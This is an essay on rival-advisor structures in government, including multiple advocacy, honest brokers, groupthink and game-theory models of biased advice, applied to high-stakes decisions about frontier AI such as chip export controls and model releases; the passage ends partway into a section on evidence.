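# Rival Advisors and High-Stakes Decisions about Frontier AI

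## Rival advisors and the AI decisions they bear on

In a rival-advisor structure, a decision-maker deliberately hears advisors who argue for opposing choices. The decision-maker, such as a president, a minister or a company's chief executive, has the authority to choose and answers for the result. Advisors supply only facts, judgments and recommendations. Political scientists have studied these structures mainly in the White House, and mostly since the 1970s. People who make decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now face similar questions.

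The usual argument for rivalry is that leaders learn most things secondhand. Information distortion is any difference between what advisors know and what the decision-maker comes to believe. It arises when someone slants, withholds or filters out a fact, or when some advisors have access to the leader and others do not, and it can happen without bad faith. In Good Authority's *Where's that team of rivals*, an essay on White House staffing, the staff's job is to balance a president's ignorance against overload, and any summary short enough to read leaves something out. Distortion gets worse as staffs grow. The White House staff went from thirty-seven people to more than a thousand in sixty-seven years, and Brookings' *Organizing the Presidency* (2002) lists distortion along the chain of command among the results. A rival who knows the same facts can tell the leader what someone else left out,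 but can also slant them the other way, leaving the leader with two distorted accounts.

Advice can fail because advisors agree too much or too little. Groupthink occurs when a group's growing agreement stops it from testing its favoured option. Haney's *Foreign-Policy Advising* (2005) recounts how the psychologist Irving Janis used the idea to explain failures such as the Bay of Pigs, the American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Polythink is the opposite, a division among advisors so deep that the group cannot reach or carry out a coherent decision. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* treats the two as dangers that presidents must avoid at the same time, so a remedy for one may cause the other.

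### Four arrangements that people confuse

A devil's advocate is a person whom a leader or group assigns to argue against the favoured option, whatever that person believes. Pope Sixtus V created the office in the late sixteenth century, and its holder documented every argument against a candidate for sainthood. American intelligence officials considered a version of it after they failed to warn of the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how William Colby, then director of central intelligence, asked for an automatic challenge to the consensus. His staff interviewed senior managers and found most of them opposed. Some thought the role drove its holder towards ever more extreme positions, partly because everyone knew it was a role. One officer asked what policymakers could do with a contrary view that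 nobody had grounds to think correct. The initiative lapsed without a decision.

During that debate General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, suggested that where agencies already disagreed, the dissenters could do the devil's advocate's work themselves, and that artificial dissent might be useful for estimates that had passed unanimously year after year. Authentic dissent is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view. Psychologists have since compared it with assigned dissent, for example in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001). Dialectical inquiry requires more from critics than either kind of dissent, because one group builds a plan and another builds a counter-plan from opposite assumptions. The leader then has a worked-out alternative as well as a list of objections.

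Managed debate takes place between people who hold different views and want different choices. Dwight Eisenhower said the only way he knew to be sure he had done his best was to gather everyone with a share of the responsibility and listen to them argue. The best-known design is Alexander George's multiple advocacy, a managed debate among advisors who really disagree and have comparable resources. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, made the executive responsible for keeping the debate balanced. Much of that work falls to an honest broker, the official who runs the debate, sees that each side gets a hearing, and does not push a choice of their own. Pfiffner (2005), in *Presidential Decision Making*, allows a looser version, in which the broker may give an opinion so long as it does not subvert the judgments of others. The risk is that once staff suspect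 the broker of slanting their views, they look for private routes to the president and the process becomes disorderly.

Outside review teams look for faults in a plan and usually have no rival plan to promote. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines a red team as one formed to subject an organisation's plans and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge, and distinguishes it from a red cell, whose members take on the viewpoint of an adversary. *Smart savvy insightful analytic tradecraft to enable homeland security*, an American text, uses "red teaming" to mean simulating the adversary. AI companies use the term more narrowly, for attempts to make a model misbehave before its public release. Modern Civil Service's *Skills, wargaming and red teaming* (2023) describes a standing review team, an office that gives the British defence secretary independent advice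 and tests strategies before the ministry carries them out.

The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that such teams take time to assemble and may be too slow for fast-moving events, so its handbook teaches ordinary staff to apply the techniques to their own work. This is quicker, but staff who review their own plan lose some of the independence that made the outside team useful.

People mistake unmanaged infighting for a rival-advisor structure because it also produces opposing advice. In Government Executive's *Donald Trump and the Danger of Management 'Adhocracy'* (2017), the former American diplomat Richard Haass described its costs as turf wars, leaks, neglected execution, and decisions reopened because an unhappy advocate has persuaded the president to reconsider. One of his examples is Trump's speech to NATO leaders in May 2017. The National Security Council and several Cabinet members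 had approved a draft that reaffirmed the alliance's promise of collective defence, but several advisors reportedly persuaded the president to remove the passage at the last moment. He had heard opposing advice, but no procedure required one side to answer the other before he chose.

### Johnson's three ways of running a staff

How much of this rivalry reaches a leader depends on how the leader organises the staff. Richard Tanner Johnson's 1974 book on six presidents, from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon, distinguished three styles. In the formalistic style, which Eisenhower and Nixon used, a hierarchy funnels information upwards and advisors discuss prepared briefs. In John Kennedy's collegial style, the president and his staff work through problems together. *Managing the White House* (1974), a Kirkus review of the book, describes Roosevelt's competitive style as giving subordinates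 overlapping authority in the hope that their clashes will produce workable policy. Roosevelt often gave one task to several people, and he created agencies that reported directly to him and encroached on the responsibilities of Cabinet departments. Michael Fullilove argues in the Lowy Institute's *The Personal President* that this was deliberate. Roosevelt sought intelligence everywhere so that no single source could capture him, and he set advisors against each other to test their arguments. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. admitted that this caused confusion and exasperation lower down.

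Johnson thought each style had strengths and weaknesses and ranked none of them first. Presidents have also mixed them, and Haney found hybrids when he applied the types to foreign-policy crises. According to Dickinson and Yuen (2013), in *Decisionmaking in the White House*, most presidents since have nonetheless adopted some variant of the formalistic style, accepting fewer choices and less information in return for quicker decisions. Dickinson and Yuen want scholars who advise presidents to reconsider competitive staffing. Roosevelt is a doubtful guide for ordinary leaders, however, because he refereed the competition among his advisors himself and had already been a governor and assistant secretary of the navy.

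### Three decisions about AI

Export controls are government rules that require a licence to sell specified goods to certain countries or users. Here the goods are advanced AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large models. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers the rules, other departments review licence applications with it, and the president can settle disputes himself. He hears from Cabinet secretaries, national security staff, and chip makers that lose sales when the government refuses a licence. The 2026 dispute over sales to China divided the Cabinet.

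A release decision is the choice of whether, when and with what limits to make an AI model available. A company's chief executive or board normally makes it, with advice from the researchers who built the model, the staff who test it for dangerous abilities, lawyers, and managers responsible for revenue. Advisors who think the model is ready may present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Governments also have an interest in some releases, and White House advisors have disagreed about how to act on that interest.

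The company is the first to respond to an incident, such as a model getting out of its test environment or a thief copying the files that contain it. Executives have to decide whether to shut the system down, whom to tell, and when work can resume. The engineers who understand the incident best may be the ones whose mistake caused it. Officials who come in later depend heavily on the company's account.

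All three are hard to advise on, partly because AI develops so quickly. Advice about what a model can do may be out of date within months, and a red team that takes weeks to form may report on a model the developer has already replaced. In 1974, Colby's managers similarly complained that many of their papers went to the National Security Council on deadlines too tight for a devil's advocate.

Leaders also cannot check most of the technical claims they hear. Few ministers could verify that a certain chip would bring a foreign laboratory a year closer to its rivals, or that a model would give no real help to someone building a weapon. When two experts disagree on such a point, the leader has to judge the experts instead of the claim. Rivalry helps if one expert can explain the other's error in terms a layperson can follow. Otherwise the leader is likely to rely on rank, confidence or personal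 trust, as they could have done without a debate.

Advisors on AI may also have a stake in the decision. They may own shares in the companies concerned, sell their products, or head a department whose budget depends on the answer. The same problem arises outside AI. Brookings traces how presidential assistants became advocates for particular interests, until the White House was a collection of interests and no longer a mediator between them. Advisors with a stake may still be right, and leaders can hardly exclude them from AI decisions, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them.

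Finally, the results come late or never. If a government refuses to sell chips, nobody can see what would have happened if it had sold them. When a company delays a model and no harm follows, the delay may have prevented an accident or merely cost the company money. Advisors on both sides can go on believing they were right, and the leader learns little about whom to trust next time.

### How to tell a better decision from a worse one

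Researchers who study advice use different measures of a "better" decision. They can count the options the leader seriously considered, assess how much of the advisors' combined knowledge was pooled before the choice, or check the accuracy of the group's factual judgments and forecasts. They can also look at speed, which matters in a crisis, and at execution, since advisors who lose an argument may carry out the choice badly or leak against it. Finally, they can look at the decision's outcome. A rival-advisor structure could easily do well on some measures and badly on others, for example by adding options while slowing the choice and leaving the people who have to implement it resentful. Haass, in Government Executive, remarks that process can even become an excuse for inaction, and gives Barack Obama's Syria policy as an example.

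Voters and shareholders care about outcomes, but one good outcome is weak evidence that a leader chose well. Suppose a careful company releases a model with a 1 per cent chance of disaster and a careless one releases a model with a 10 per cent chance. The careful company is only 1.1 times as likely to avoid disaster (99 per cent against 90 per cent), but the careless one is ten times as likely to cause it. A disaster is therefore much stronger evidence of carelessness than an uneventful release is of care. These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry holds wherever disasters are rare.

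People make this inference badly even when they have all the facts. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave twenty students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). Their average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, success added 0.70 to the rating.

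That experiment was small, and because each student saw both versions of a case, many remembered and repeated their earlier answer. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) replicated it with 692 people and compared ratings from separate groups. The gap was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. It was still 0.64 among participants who said outcomes should not count.

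Outcomes can still be useful evidence, and Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which a judge may fairly use them. The first is a series of similar decisions, where the results gradually reveal the true odds, as repeated draws reveal the share of red cards in an unknown deck. AI decisions have offered few such series so far, because each generation of chips and models differs from the last. The second is a case where the decision-maker knew much more than the judge and has reason to mislead the judge about what they knew. A company explaining an accident to a regulator fits this description fairly well, so an investigator should not ignore the outcome.

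Across many decisions, better processes do seem to go with better results. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, scored presidential decision making in 19 crises for seven symptoms of a defective process and had outside experts rate how each crisis ended. Crises with many symptoms tended to end worse for American interests and to raise international conflict more. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, objected that newer evidence on the Cuban missile crisis, the best-documented case, showed that the study's sources were incomplete. But Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, found a similar link in 31 later cases, with 21 experts rating the outcomes.

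Outcome bias could account for some of that link. The process scores in the later study came from case histories written by historians who knew how each episode had ended. A historian who knows that a policy failed may look harder for flaws in how it was decided.

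## The theory of multiple advocacy in government

Alexander George developed multiple advocacy by studying cases in which American presidents decided whether to commit forces, intervene or escalate abroad. He proposed that the president's staff organise disagreements between departments into a debate with rules. A common alternative was a strong central staff that would discourage or neutralise such disagreements. George called his approach a "mixed system" because it combined central management with open participation.

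### Why ordinary departmental conflict misinforms a leader

The political scientist Charles Lindblom had defended a process he called partisan mutual adjustment, in which agencies pursue their own aims and adapt to one another's moves, sometimes without communicating at all. On a view of this kind, the constant disagreements among departments could give a president rival advice without any special arrangement. George worried that the best-placed agency would win such contests even if it was poorly informed. He cited the defence analyst Henry Rowen, who had observed that agencies differ widely in bargaining power and that the powerful ones do not necessarily have better information.

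Departments may also prefer to keep a disagreement away from the president. One of George's examples is Richard Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. Hardly anyone apart from the Army's specialists wanted to keep them, but the question had not reached the president because the heads of the Defense and State Departments both thought that proposing a change would hurt them too much politically. Nobody had lied to the president, but his advisors' silence had left him misinformed. The question came up only when the White House began ordering formal studies of policy questions.

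Committees can have the same effect. In the American system, officials from several departments draft options, their deputies refine them, and Cabinet members shape the final recommendation. In *The National Security Council's Decision-Making Process*, the Federation of American Scientists complained to Mike Waltz, the incoming national security advisor, that presidents often see only consensus recommendations that preserve the status quo. Henry Kissinger made a similar complaint in 1969, describing the National Security Council's conclusions as "the attainable consensus among sovereign departments". Officials can also fake a choice by surrounding the option they want with "straw man" options that no president would pick.

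Weak coordination causes different problems. Burke (2024), in *The National Security Advisor and Staff*, describes how staff papers satisfied nobody in the Truman years and departments increasingly sent their own drafts straight to the National Security Council. The president's advisors then clashed in meetings over proposals that no one had compared beforehand.

### Three tasks and nine malfunctions

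George gave the executive three tasks. The executive has to make sure that the advocates cover the options worth considering, and may have to recruit someone from outside the organisation if no insider will speak for one of them. The executive must also equalise the advocates' resources or compensate for the differences. Those resources include competence, analytical staff, skill in argument, access to the president, a reputation for having his trust, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the press. If a department with forty analysts and an agency with one official both take part, the president will hear a better-prepared case from the department.

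The remaining task is to catch malfunctions before they affect the choice. George used the word narrowly, for cases in which an organisation fails to do what a rational decision-maker would do: look for information and options, analyse them, and choose. He set individual psychological errors aside, and he judged the process separately from its outcome. His nine malfunctions are, in paraphrase:

1. The leader and the advisors agree too quickly on what the problem is and how to respond.
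2. Advisors disagree in front of the leader, but their debate leaves out serious options or explanations.
3. Nobody speaks for an unpopular option.
4. Advisors settle their differences among themselves and bring the leader a unanimous recommendation.
5. Advisors privately agree that the leader must face a hard decision, and nobody tells the leader so.
6. The leader depends on a single channel of information.
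7. Only the advocates of a plan have examined its key assumptions.
8. An advisor objects to the course the leader prefers, and the leader does not ask anyone qualified to examine the objection.
9. The leader takes comfort in a consensus without finding out how firm it is or how the advisors reached it.

The American decision to fight in Korea in 1950 comes close to the first. Richard Snyder and Glenn Paige, who studied it, pointed out that the way officials define a situation can rule out every course of action but one before anyone asks for alternatives.

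Leaders can themselves cause multiple advocacy to malfunction. By one account, Lyndon Johnson asked for all the options on Vietnam, but his advisors converged on bombing the North. Other accounts suggest that he had repeatedly made clear he did not intend to lose South Vietnam, so the advisors may have been following his wishes. When Vice-President Hubert Humphrey made a last attempt to prevent the bombing in February 1965, the White House received his views coldly and kept him out of its inner councils for some months. This gave other advisors who saw it a reason to keep their objections private.

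Vigorous debate does not make up for missing facts. George considered the 1954 debate over American intervention in Indochina an unusually effective case of multiple advocacy, yet he found that none of the participants had adequate analysis to support their statements. General Matthew Ridgway, who strongly opposed intervention, was preparing a detailed study, but he seems to have formally submitted it only after Eisenhower had decided not to intervene.

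Extra channels of information help if they fail for different reasons. George drew on Martin Landau, who had argued from engineering that duplication can make a system more reliable than any of its parts, so overlapping agencies are not always wasteful. Suppose that each of two offices misses a warning one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it only one time in twenty-five. If both rely on the same report, they miss it together one time in five, and the second office only makes the first look confirmed. The same problem affects AI decisions, where advisors on opposite sides may have only the developer's own test results to argue about.

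### When the system should work

Renshon and Renshon (2008), in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making*, set out George's conditions for multiple advocacy, drawing on George's later work with Eric Stern. The advocates must hold sufficiently diverse views, without major differences in influence, information, competence, analytical resources or persuasive skill. The president or someone at that level must take part to monitor and regulate the debate. Advisors must also have enough time to answer each other.

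These conditions are harder to meet than they seem, because an organisation can satisfy the demand for diversity by inviting a dissenter and then ignoring him. Renshon and Renshon stress the leader's part in preventing this. George cast the leader as a magistrate who presides over the argument, can strengthen a weak side, and decides at the end. Because advisors then compete for the magistrate's attention, they have less reason to fight each other directly. George also thought that a leader with the authority to decide might keep the benefits of conflict while avoiding the deadlock that laboratory groups reached when they had to agree by vote.

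Adequate time is the condition least likely to be met. Roger Hilsman, who had earlier written about policy debate, added the condition that circumstances should not demand speed. George expected crises to strain multiple advocacy just when leaders most needed to examine their options from many sides. He also admitted that his evidence came only from decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation, and that scholars would need a broader base to know which other problems the system suits. None of his cases resembles licensing a commercial technology, so applying his conditions to AI means extending them by analogy.

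### The honest broker's job

George assigned the daily work to the president's special assistant for national security affairs, the official now known as the national security advisor. He called the role "custodian"; later writers mostly say honest broker. Burke lists the six duties that George gave it:

- balance the resources of the participants;
- strengthen the weaker advocates;
- bring in new advisors to argue for unpopular options;
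- open new channels of information;
- arrange independent evaluation of premises and options;
- watch the process for malfunctions and correct them.

No national security advisor has taken on all six, even under Eisenhower. Burke reduces the role to something more practicable, a concern for the fair representation of everyone's views and for the quality of the process.

George thought the custodian should not also advise the president on policy, defend existing policy in public, guard the president's personal power or carry out decisions. Advising conflicts with the custodian's role because the custodian sets agendas, chooses which papers go forward, writes cover notes and sees the president most days. Someone with those powers who wants a particular result can win without refuting anyone, by delaying an opponent's paper or summarising it badly. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser under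 Kennedy and Johnson, often urged Johnson to explore the options on Vietnam more deeply, but his memos sometimes leaned towards the courses he preferred.

Other advisors react once they suspect this. Brent Scowcroft, who was national security advisor to Gerald Ford and George H. W. Bush, told Burke, "If you are not an honest broker the system doesn't work well." Colleagues have to believe that their views will reach the president intact. To protect that belief, when the president said at their morning meeting that he wanted to do something, Scowcroft agreed, then telephoned the other senior advisors to ask whether they saw a problem. Colin Powell, who did the job under Ronald Reagan, brought a note-taker to his private meetings with the president.

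The clearest failure, the Iran-Contra affair, came shortly before Powell's tenure. Reagan's national security staff ran a secret sale of arms to Iran and diverted money to rebels in Nicaragua. The Tower Commission, which reviewed the affair for the president, found that the staff had taken direct control of the operation, that senior advisors reviewed it too rarely, and that nobody vetted it properly below Cabinet level. It warned that a national security advisor who becomes a strong advocate may cut the president off from his other advisors' unedited views. The broker's staff were also running the policy, so the people responsible for arranging a critical review had the most to lose from one.

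A complete ban on advocacy by the custodian may still go too far. In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens tested George's design on the first two years of Jimmy Carter's presidency, which came close to it. He examined proposals for deep cuts in nuclear arms, the war in the Horn of Africa, the normalization of relations with China, and the fall of the Shah of Iran. When Carter's advisors broadly agreed, the procedure did not produce a range of options, and the custodian could help by joining the debate. Moens (1990), *Foreign Policy Under Carter*, uses the same cases to show Zbigniew Brzezinski turning from broker into advocate. Moens traced the breakdown to a custodian who disregarded the free flow of information and open participation among the advisors, not to advocacy alone.

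Four decisions by one president are too few to settle the question, but the experience of Anthony Lake, Bill Clinton's first national security advisor, supports the same conclusion. In 1995 Lake pushed his own plan for ending the war in Bosnia as hard as he could, while making sure that everyone's views were heard. He thought advocacy was acceptable if the other advisors knew what he was telling the president. Burke would also give those who disagree a right of appeal. On this view, a company's chief of staff could recommend releasing a model if the head of safety testing knew about the recommendation and could respond before the chief executive decided.

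### Destler's objections

I. M. Destler, then at the Brookings Institution, doubted that the custodian could do the job. In *Comment*, a reply published with George's article, Destler (1972) objected that George had defined the role carefully but paid little attention to how its holder would get the leverage to perform it. George had pointed to Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's assistant, as a model of a well-defined role, but Destler thought Cutler had far less influence than a custodian would need.

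The objection exposes a difficulty in the design. A broker needs standing to tell a secretary of defense that his paper is one-sided, and in Washington that standing comes mostly from the president's confidence. But a president who has that confidence in a broker will usually want the broker's own opinion. Destler himself later accepted that the national security advisor could give discreet advice in moderation, but he opposed strong and visible advocacy except for priorities the president had already set.

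Destler also argued that advisors can constrain a leader. He quoted Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, who wrote that a president who chooses between conflicting advice also chooses between the advisors, honouring some and rebuffing others. Presidents are therefore slow to overrule a Cabinet member who has committed his prestige to a position. Formal debate could make them more reluctant, since everyone in the room learns who lost. Sorensen also expected a president to listen more closely to the person who must carry out a decision than to an onlooker. That preference weakens the second of George's tasks, because staff and access cannot give an outside scientist the weight of a secretary whose department will do the work.

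Another problem is execution. George concentrated on how a president reaches a choice, while Destler followed Graham Allison and Morton Halperin, who argued that much of what government agencies do does not result from senior officials' decisions. Kissinger had complained that outsiders imagined agencies consistently followed presidential orders, when he spent considerable time making sure they did. A president could hear an excellent debate and still see little change in what the departments did. George's rule that the custodian should not carry out policy makes this problem harder, because it leaves execution to the departments, including those that lost the debate.

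George had supplied part of an answer in his article. Drawing on management research, he described an effective decision as having three parts: its quality, its acceptance by the people who must execute it, and the time it takes. These can conflict, and he agreed with the psychologist Victor Vroom that quality should weigh most heavily in irreversible strategic decisions. That is a reasonable reply to complaints about delay and cost when the stakes are high and the choice is permanent. A company that publishes a model's files for anyone to download cannot take them back, so a week of argument beforehand is worth the delay. The reply is weaker for a decision that the leader can revise next month, and it does not address Sorensen's point, because a proud Cabinet member is no easier to overrule when the decision is irreversible.

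### Too much agreement and too much division

Most writers on high-level advice have worried about too much agreement among advisers. As Brookings (2013) noted, they usually prescribe more information, more discussion and more chances to hear dissent. Janis's theory of groupthink explains why. Members of a close-knit group want to stay united, so they overlook the limits of the policy they favour, overestimate its chances of success, and fail to consider alternatives. Each member may have private doubts, but each takes the others' silence as confidence.

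Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, place groupthink and polythink at opposite ends of a scale and expect good decision making to lie towards the middle. In a group with polythink, advisors disagree even about what the problem is. They leak to undermine positions they oppose, withhold information from each other, and describe the same choice in opposite terms. During the 2012 debate over arming Syrian rebels, Barack Obama's close political aides stressed the danger that weapons would end up with extremists, while David Petraeus, the CIA director, stressed what the United States would lose in neighbouring Iraq if it stayed out. Each side gave the president relevant information but played down the rest.

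Divided groups often settle on whatever offends the fewest members. As a candidate, Obama promised to withdraw troops from Iraq in sixteen months. Some commanders wanted twenty-three, and as president he chose nineteen. Mintz and Wayne treat this as a lowest-common-denominator decision, driven by the need to balance viewpoints. It might also have been a sensible compromise between political and military risks, and the number alone is not enough to tell which it was. Sometimes a divided group reaches no new decision. In their account, the Obama administration fell back on containing Iran in 2009 because it could not get agreement on anything else.

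Polythink, like groupthink, can narrow a leader's choices. A leader facing an unwieldy argument quickly discards some options to make it manageable, then avoids reconsidering them because that would restart the quarrel. An observer who sees only a short list of options therefore cannot tell which disorder produced it. Mintz and Wayne propose comparing the options and criteria that each member has in mind. If the lists are nearly identical, the group leans towards groupthink, and if they barely overlap, towards polythink. This test is clearer than counting symptoms, but it requires records of what each advisor thought at the time.

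George's system counters groupthink by adding organised disagreement, but without a strong broker and a leader willing to decide, it could push the group into polythink. Mintz and Wayne's remedy is a group with diverse opinions and general agreement on strategic goals. George seems to have wanted broader diversity than this, and such agreement may be unavailable when advisors disagree about the goals themselves. An official who wants to sell chips to keep foreign buyers dependent on American technology may share an aim with one who wants to withhold them to slow a rival's progress, while an official concerned mainly with export revenue may not share that aim.

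Mintz and Wayne also think that division, when a leader manages it well, can reduce errors such as overconfidence, since one member's optimism may offset another's pessimism. They concede that slanted accounts are unlikely to cancel out completely unless the advocates are equally persuasive and influential. This supports George's insistence on equal resources. When one side has more access and better speakers, a leader who hears both may adopt the stronger side's distortion and wrongly believe that the debate corrected it.

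### Devil's advocacy compared with multiple advocacy

Three decades after his original article, George reviewed the evidence with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*. They judged that devil's advocacy helped somewhat to promote diverse views and reduce conformity, despite serious difficulties in putting it into practice. They were more positive about multiple advocacy because practices associated with it had improved decisions and uncovered avoidable errors. But governments had applied it so unevenly that George and Stern found it hard to evaluate. Their findings therefore support particular practices, such as giving a dissenter real access, more firmly than the whole system, which no administration has fully implemented.

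The two methods differ in what a dissenter will do after speaking. Renshon and Renshon, following George and Stern, explain that a true dissenter uses all available resources to build a coalition that can block or overturn the majority. A person assigned to object is unlikely to do this. James Thomson, a former official who wrote about Vietnam policy, described how the government "domesticated" its doubters by giving them a recognised role. Colleagues could hear the expected objection, feel that they had considered it, and carry on.

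Authentic dissenters can suffer the same fate. Johnson reportedly marginalised George Ball, the undersecretary of state who argued against escalation in Vietnam. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, was the lone sceptic of the plan to rescue American hostages in Iran, and Carter gave the failed mission final approval at a meeting held just after Vance had left town. Both governments had the right dissenter, but the leader did not benefit. Both methods depend on a leader who wants to hear objections, and neither can make a leader want to hear them.

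A better design can do only so much, because presidents tend to choose an advisory system that suits how they absorb information, how much conflict they can stand and how much control they want. They rarely change the system once it is running, even partway through a decision that is going badly. A president who dislikes open argument will probably not adopt multiple advocacy on a scholar's recommendation, or keep to its rules if he does. Leaders therefore need to have the arrangement in place before an emergency. A chief executive who learns overnight that a model has escaped its test environment will use whatever advisors and habits the company already has.

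### A checklist for the AI cases

George's conditions, together with the objections to them, yield seven questions that an observer can ask about any decision on chips, model releases or laboratory accidents:

1. Did people who really held opposing views argue for each serious option, including the unpopular ones?
2. Did they have comparable access to the leader, technical information and analytical help?
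3. Did the leader hear the disagreement directly, before committing to a choice?
4. Did someone without a preferred outcome run the process, or at least disclose their advice to the other side?
5. Did anyone independent of the advocates check the main factual claims?
6. Did each side have time to answer the other?
7. Did the leader then make a clear decision, and did the people who lost the argument carry it out?

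## Formal models of biased advice

George expected advisors to slant their accounts and thought that opponents with comparable resources would expose the slant. Economists have examined both ideas with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. They specify what each person knows and wants, then look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. In an equilibrium, the leader knows what the advisor wants and interprets the advice accordingly. Real leaders are often less shrewd, so these models cannot predict what a particular cabinet will do, but they show which conditions a claim about rivalry depends on.

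### What a biased advisor can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. An advisor who knows something the leader does not sends the leader a message, and the leader then acts. The advisor faces no penalty for any message, and the leader cannot check whether it is true.

Suppose a chief executive has to decide how openly to release a model, on a scale from 0 (keep it inside the company) to 1 (let anyone download it). The best level depends on facts that only the head of product knows, and before she hears from him she thinks every level is equally likely to be best. Her loss is the square of the gap between her choice and the best level, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The head of product's loss has the same form, but the level he prefers is always 0.1 higher than the one that is best for her, and this difference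 is his bias.

He cannot credibly tell her the exact best level. If she took his figure at face value, he would add 0.1 to it. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so he would add 0.2, and so on, until she could learn nothing from an exact figure. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the advisor reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1 there can be at most two intervals, so the head of product can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3".

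The dividing line falls at 0.3 because a line there gives the advisor no reason to lie. If the chief executive hears "below 0.3", her best choice is the midpoint, 0.15, and if she hears "above 0.3", it is 0.65. When the true level is exactly 0.3, he would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices. He therefore prefers 0.15 when the true level is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so the honest message always suits him. If the line were at 0.5, her choices would be 0.25 and 0.75. At a true level of 0.45 he would want 0.55, which is nearer to 0.75, so he would mislead her by saying "above 0.5".

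In this version of the model, each interval must be 0.4 longer than the one below it, which is four times the bias. Two intervals of 0.3 and 0.7 fit on the scale, but three would need a scale at least 1.2 long. The intervals are unequal because the chief executive learns more when the head of product argues against his own interest. "Keep it fairly closed" narrows the answer to less than a third of the scale, while "open it up" leaves more than two thirds.

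Within an interval, the expected squared error is the length squared divided by twelve. Averaged over the two intervals, this is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she had no advice, so even quite biased advice removes more than half of her expected loss. At a bias of 0.25 or more, two intervals no longer fit and the head of product conveys no information. At a bias of 0.025, four intervals fit and the expected loss falls to about 0.008.

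In this model nobody is fooled, and the chief executive's choices are right on average but less precise than they would be with honest advice. The head of product would also do better if he could commit to being honest. She would do better to let him decide than to ask him and decide herself. His choice would always be 0.1 away from her ideal, for a loss of 0.01, which is a third of her loss when she asks him and decides herself. With these assumptions, letting him decide is better for her than having no advice as long as the bias is below about 0.29. A president or chief executive who must answer for the result may not be able to hand over the decision, and may not know how large the bias is.

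### When another advisor helps

Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, added a second advisor to this model. Both advisors know the truth exactly, and they speak in turn, in front of each other and the leader. Whether the second advisor helps depends on whether the two lean the same way.

If both advisors want more openness than is best, the chief executive cannot keep them honest by announcing that she will follow the lower of their two figures. Neither gains by exaggerating while the other is honest, but if the first to speak adds a little, the second, who also wants more, will match it. In Krishna and Morgan's example, the advisors have biases of 0.025 and about 0.11, and the leader's expected loss is 0.0083 if she consults only the less biased one. Consulting both without either knowing about the other would lower it slightly, to 0.0081. When the advisors know about each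 other, the best equilibrium Krishna and Morgan found in which both messages matter has a loss of 0.0247, about three times that with the less biased advisor alone. She should therefore listen only to that advisor. Similarly, two executives whose bonuses both depend on an early launch give her no more useful advice than the less eager one would alone.

Advisors with opposite biases can do far better. Suppose the head of safety wants a release 0.1 less open than is best, and the head of product wants one 0.1 more open. The head of safety recommends a level of openness first. The chief executive will follow that recommendation unless the head of product then recommends a level at least 0.2 higher, in which case she will follow his.

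Suppose the best level is 0.5 and the head of safety reports it honestly. The head of product would like 0.6. He can accept 0.5 or object and get 0.7, and since both are 0.1 away from what he wants, he has no reason to object. If the head of safety reports 0.45 instead, the head of product can get 0.65 by objecting. That is closer to 0.6 than 0.45 is, so he objects. The head of safety ends up with 0.65 instead of 0.5 and would have done better to tell the truth.

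This works for any true level below 0.8. Above that, a figure 0.2 higher would exceed 1, the top of the scale, so the chief executive learns only that the true level is between 0.8 and 1. Her expected loss is about 0.0007, compared with 0.031 when she heard only the head of product.

The improvement is large, but the rule that produces it requires the leader to know how biased her advisors are as well as in which direction. The gap of 0.2 is exactly twice the head of product's bias of 0.1. If his bias were 0.2, he would object even to honest reports, and if it were below 0.1, the head of safety could distort the figure slightly without his objecting. Krishna and Morgan also found that two extremists, advisors whose bias is at least half the scale in this example, reveal nothing, separately or together. Consulting an extremist last does not help either.

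Even under good conditions, the exchange may not be useful, because there is always an equilibrium in which the leader ignores everybody and the advisors, knowing this, say nothing informative. The order of speaking can matter too. In an earlier model by Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel, advisors with equal and opposite biases spoke at the same time and conveyed nothing once the bias passed a quarter of the scale. Krishna and Morgan showed that when one advisor speaks after the other, the leader can still learn the exact truth over part of the scale. It is uncertain whether real people would arrive at such a rule. In a laboratory version, Minozzi and Woon (2019) found that decision-makers did no better with a second opinion, whether or not the advisors' interests conflicted.

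### Evidence that advisors can hide but not fake

Much advice comes with documents, test logs or data that a leader can check. Economists usually model this by assuming that an advisor can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

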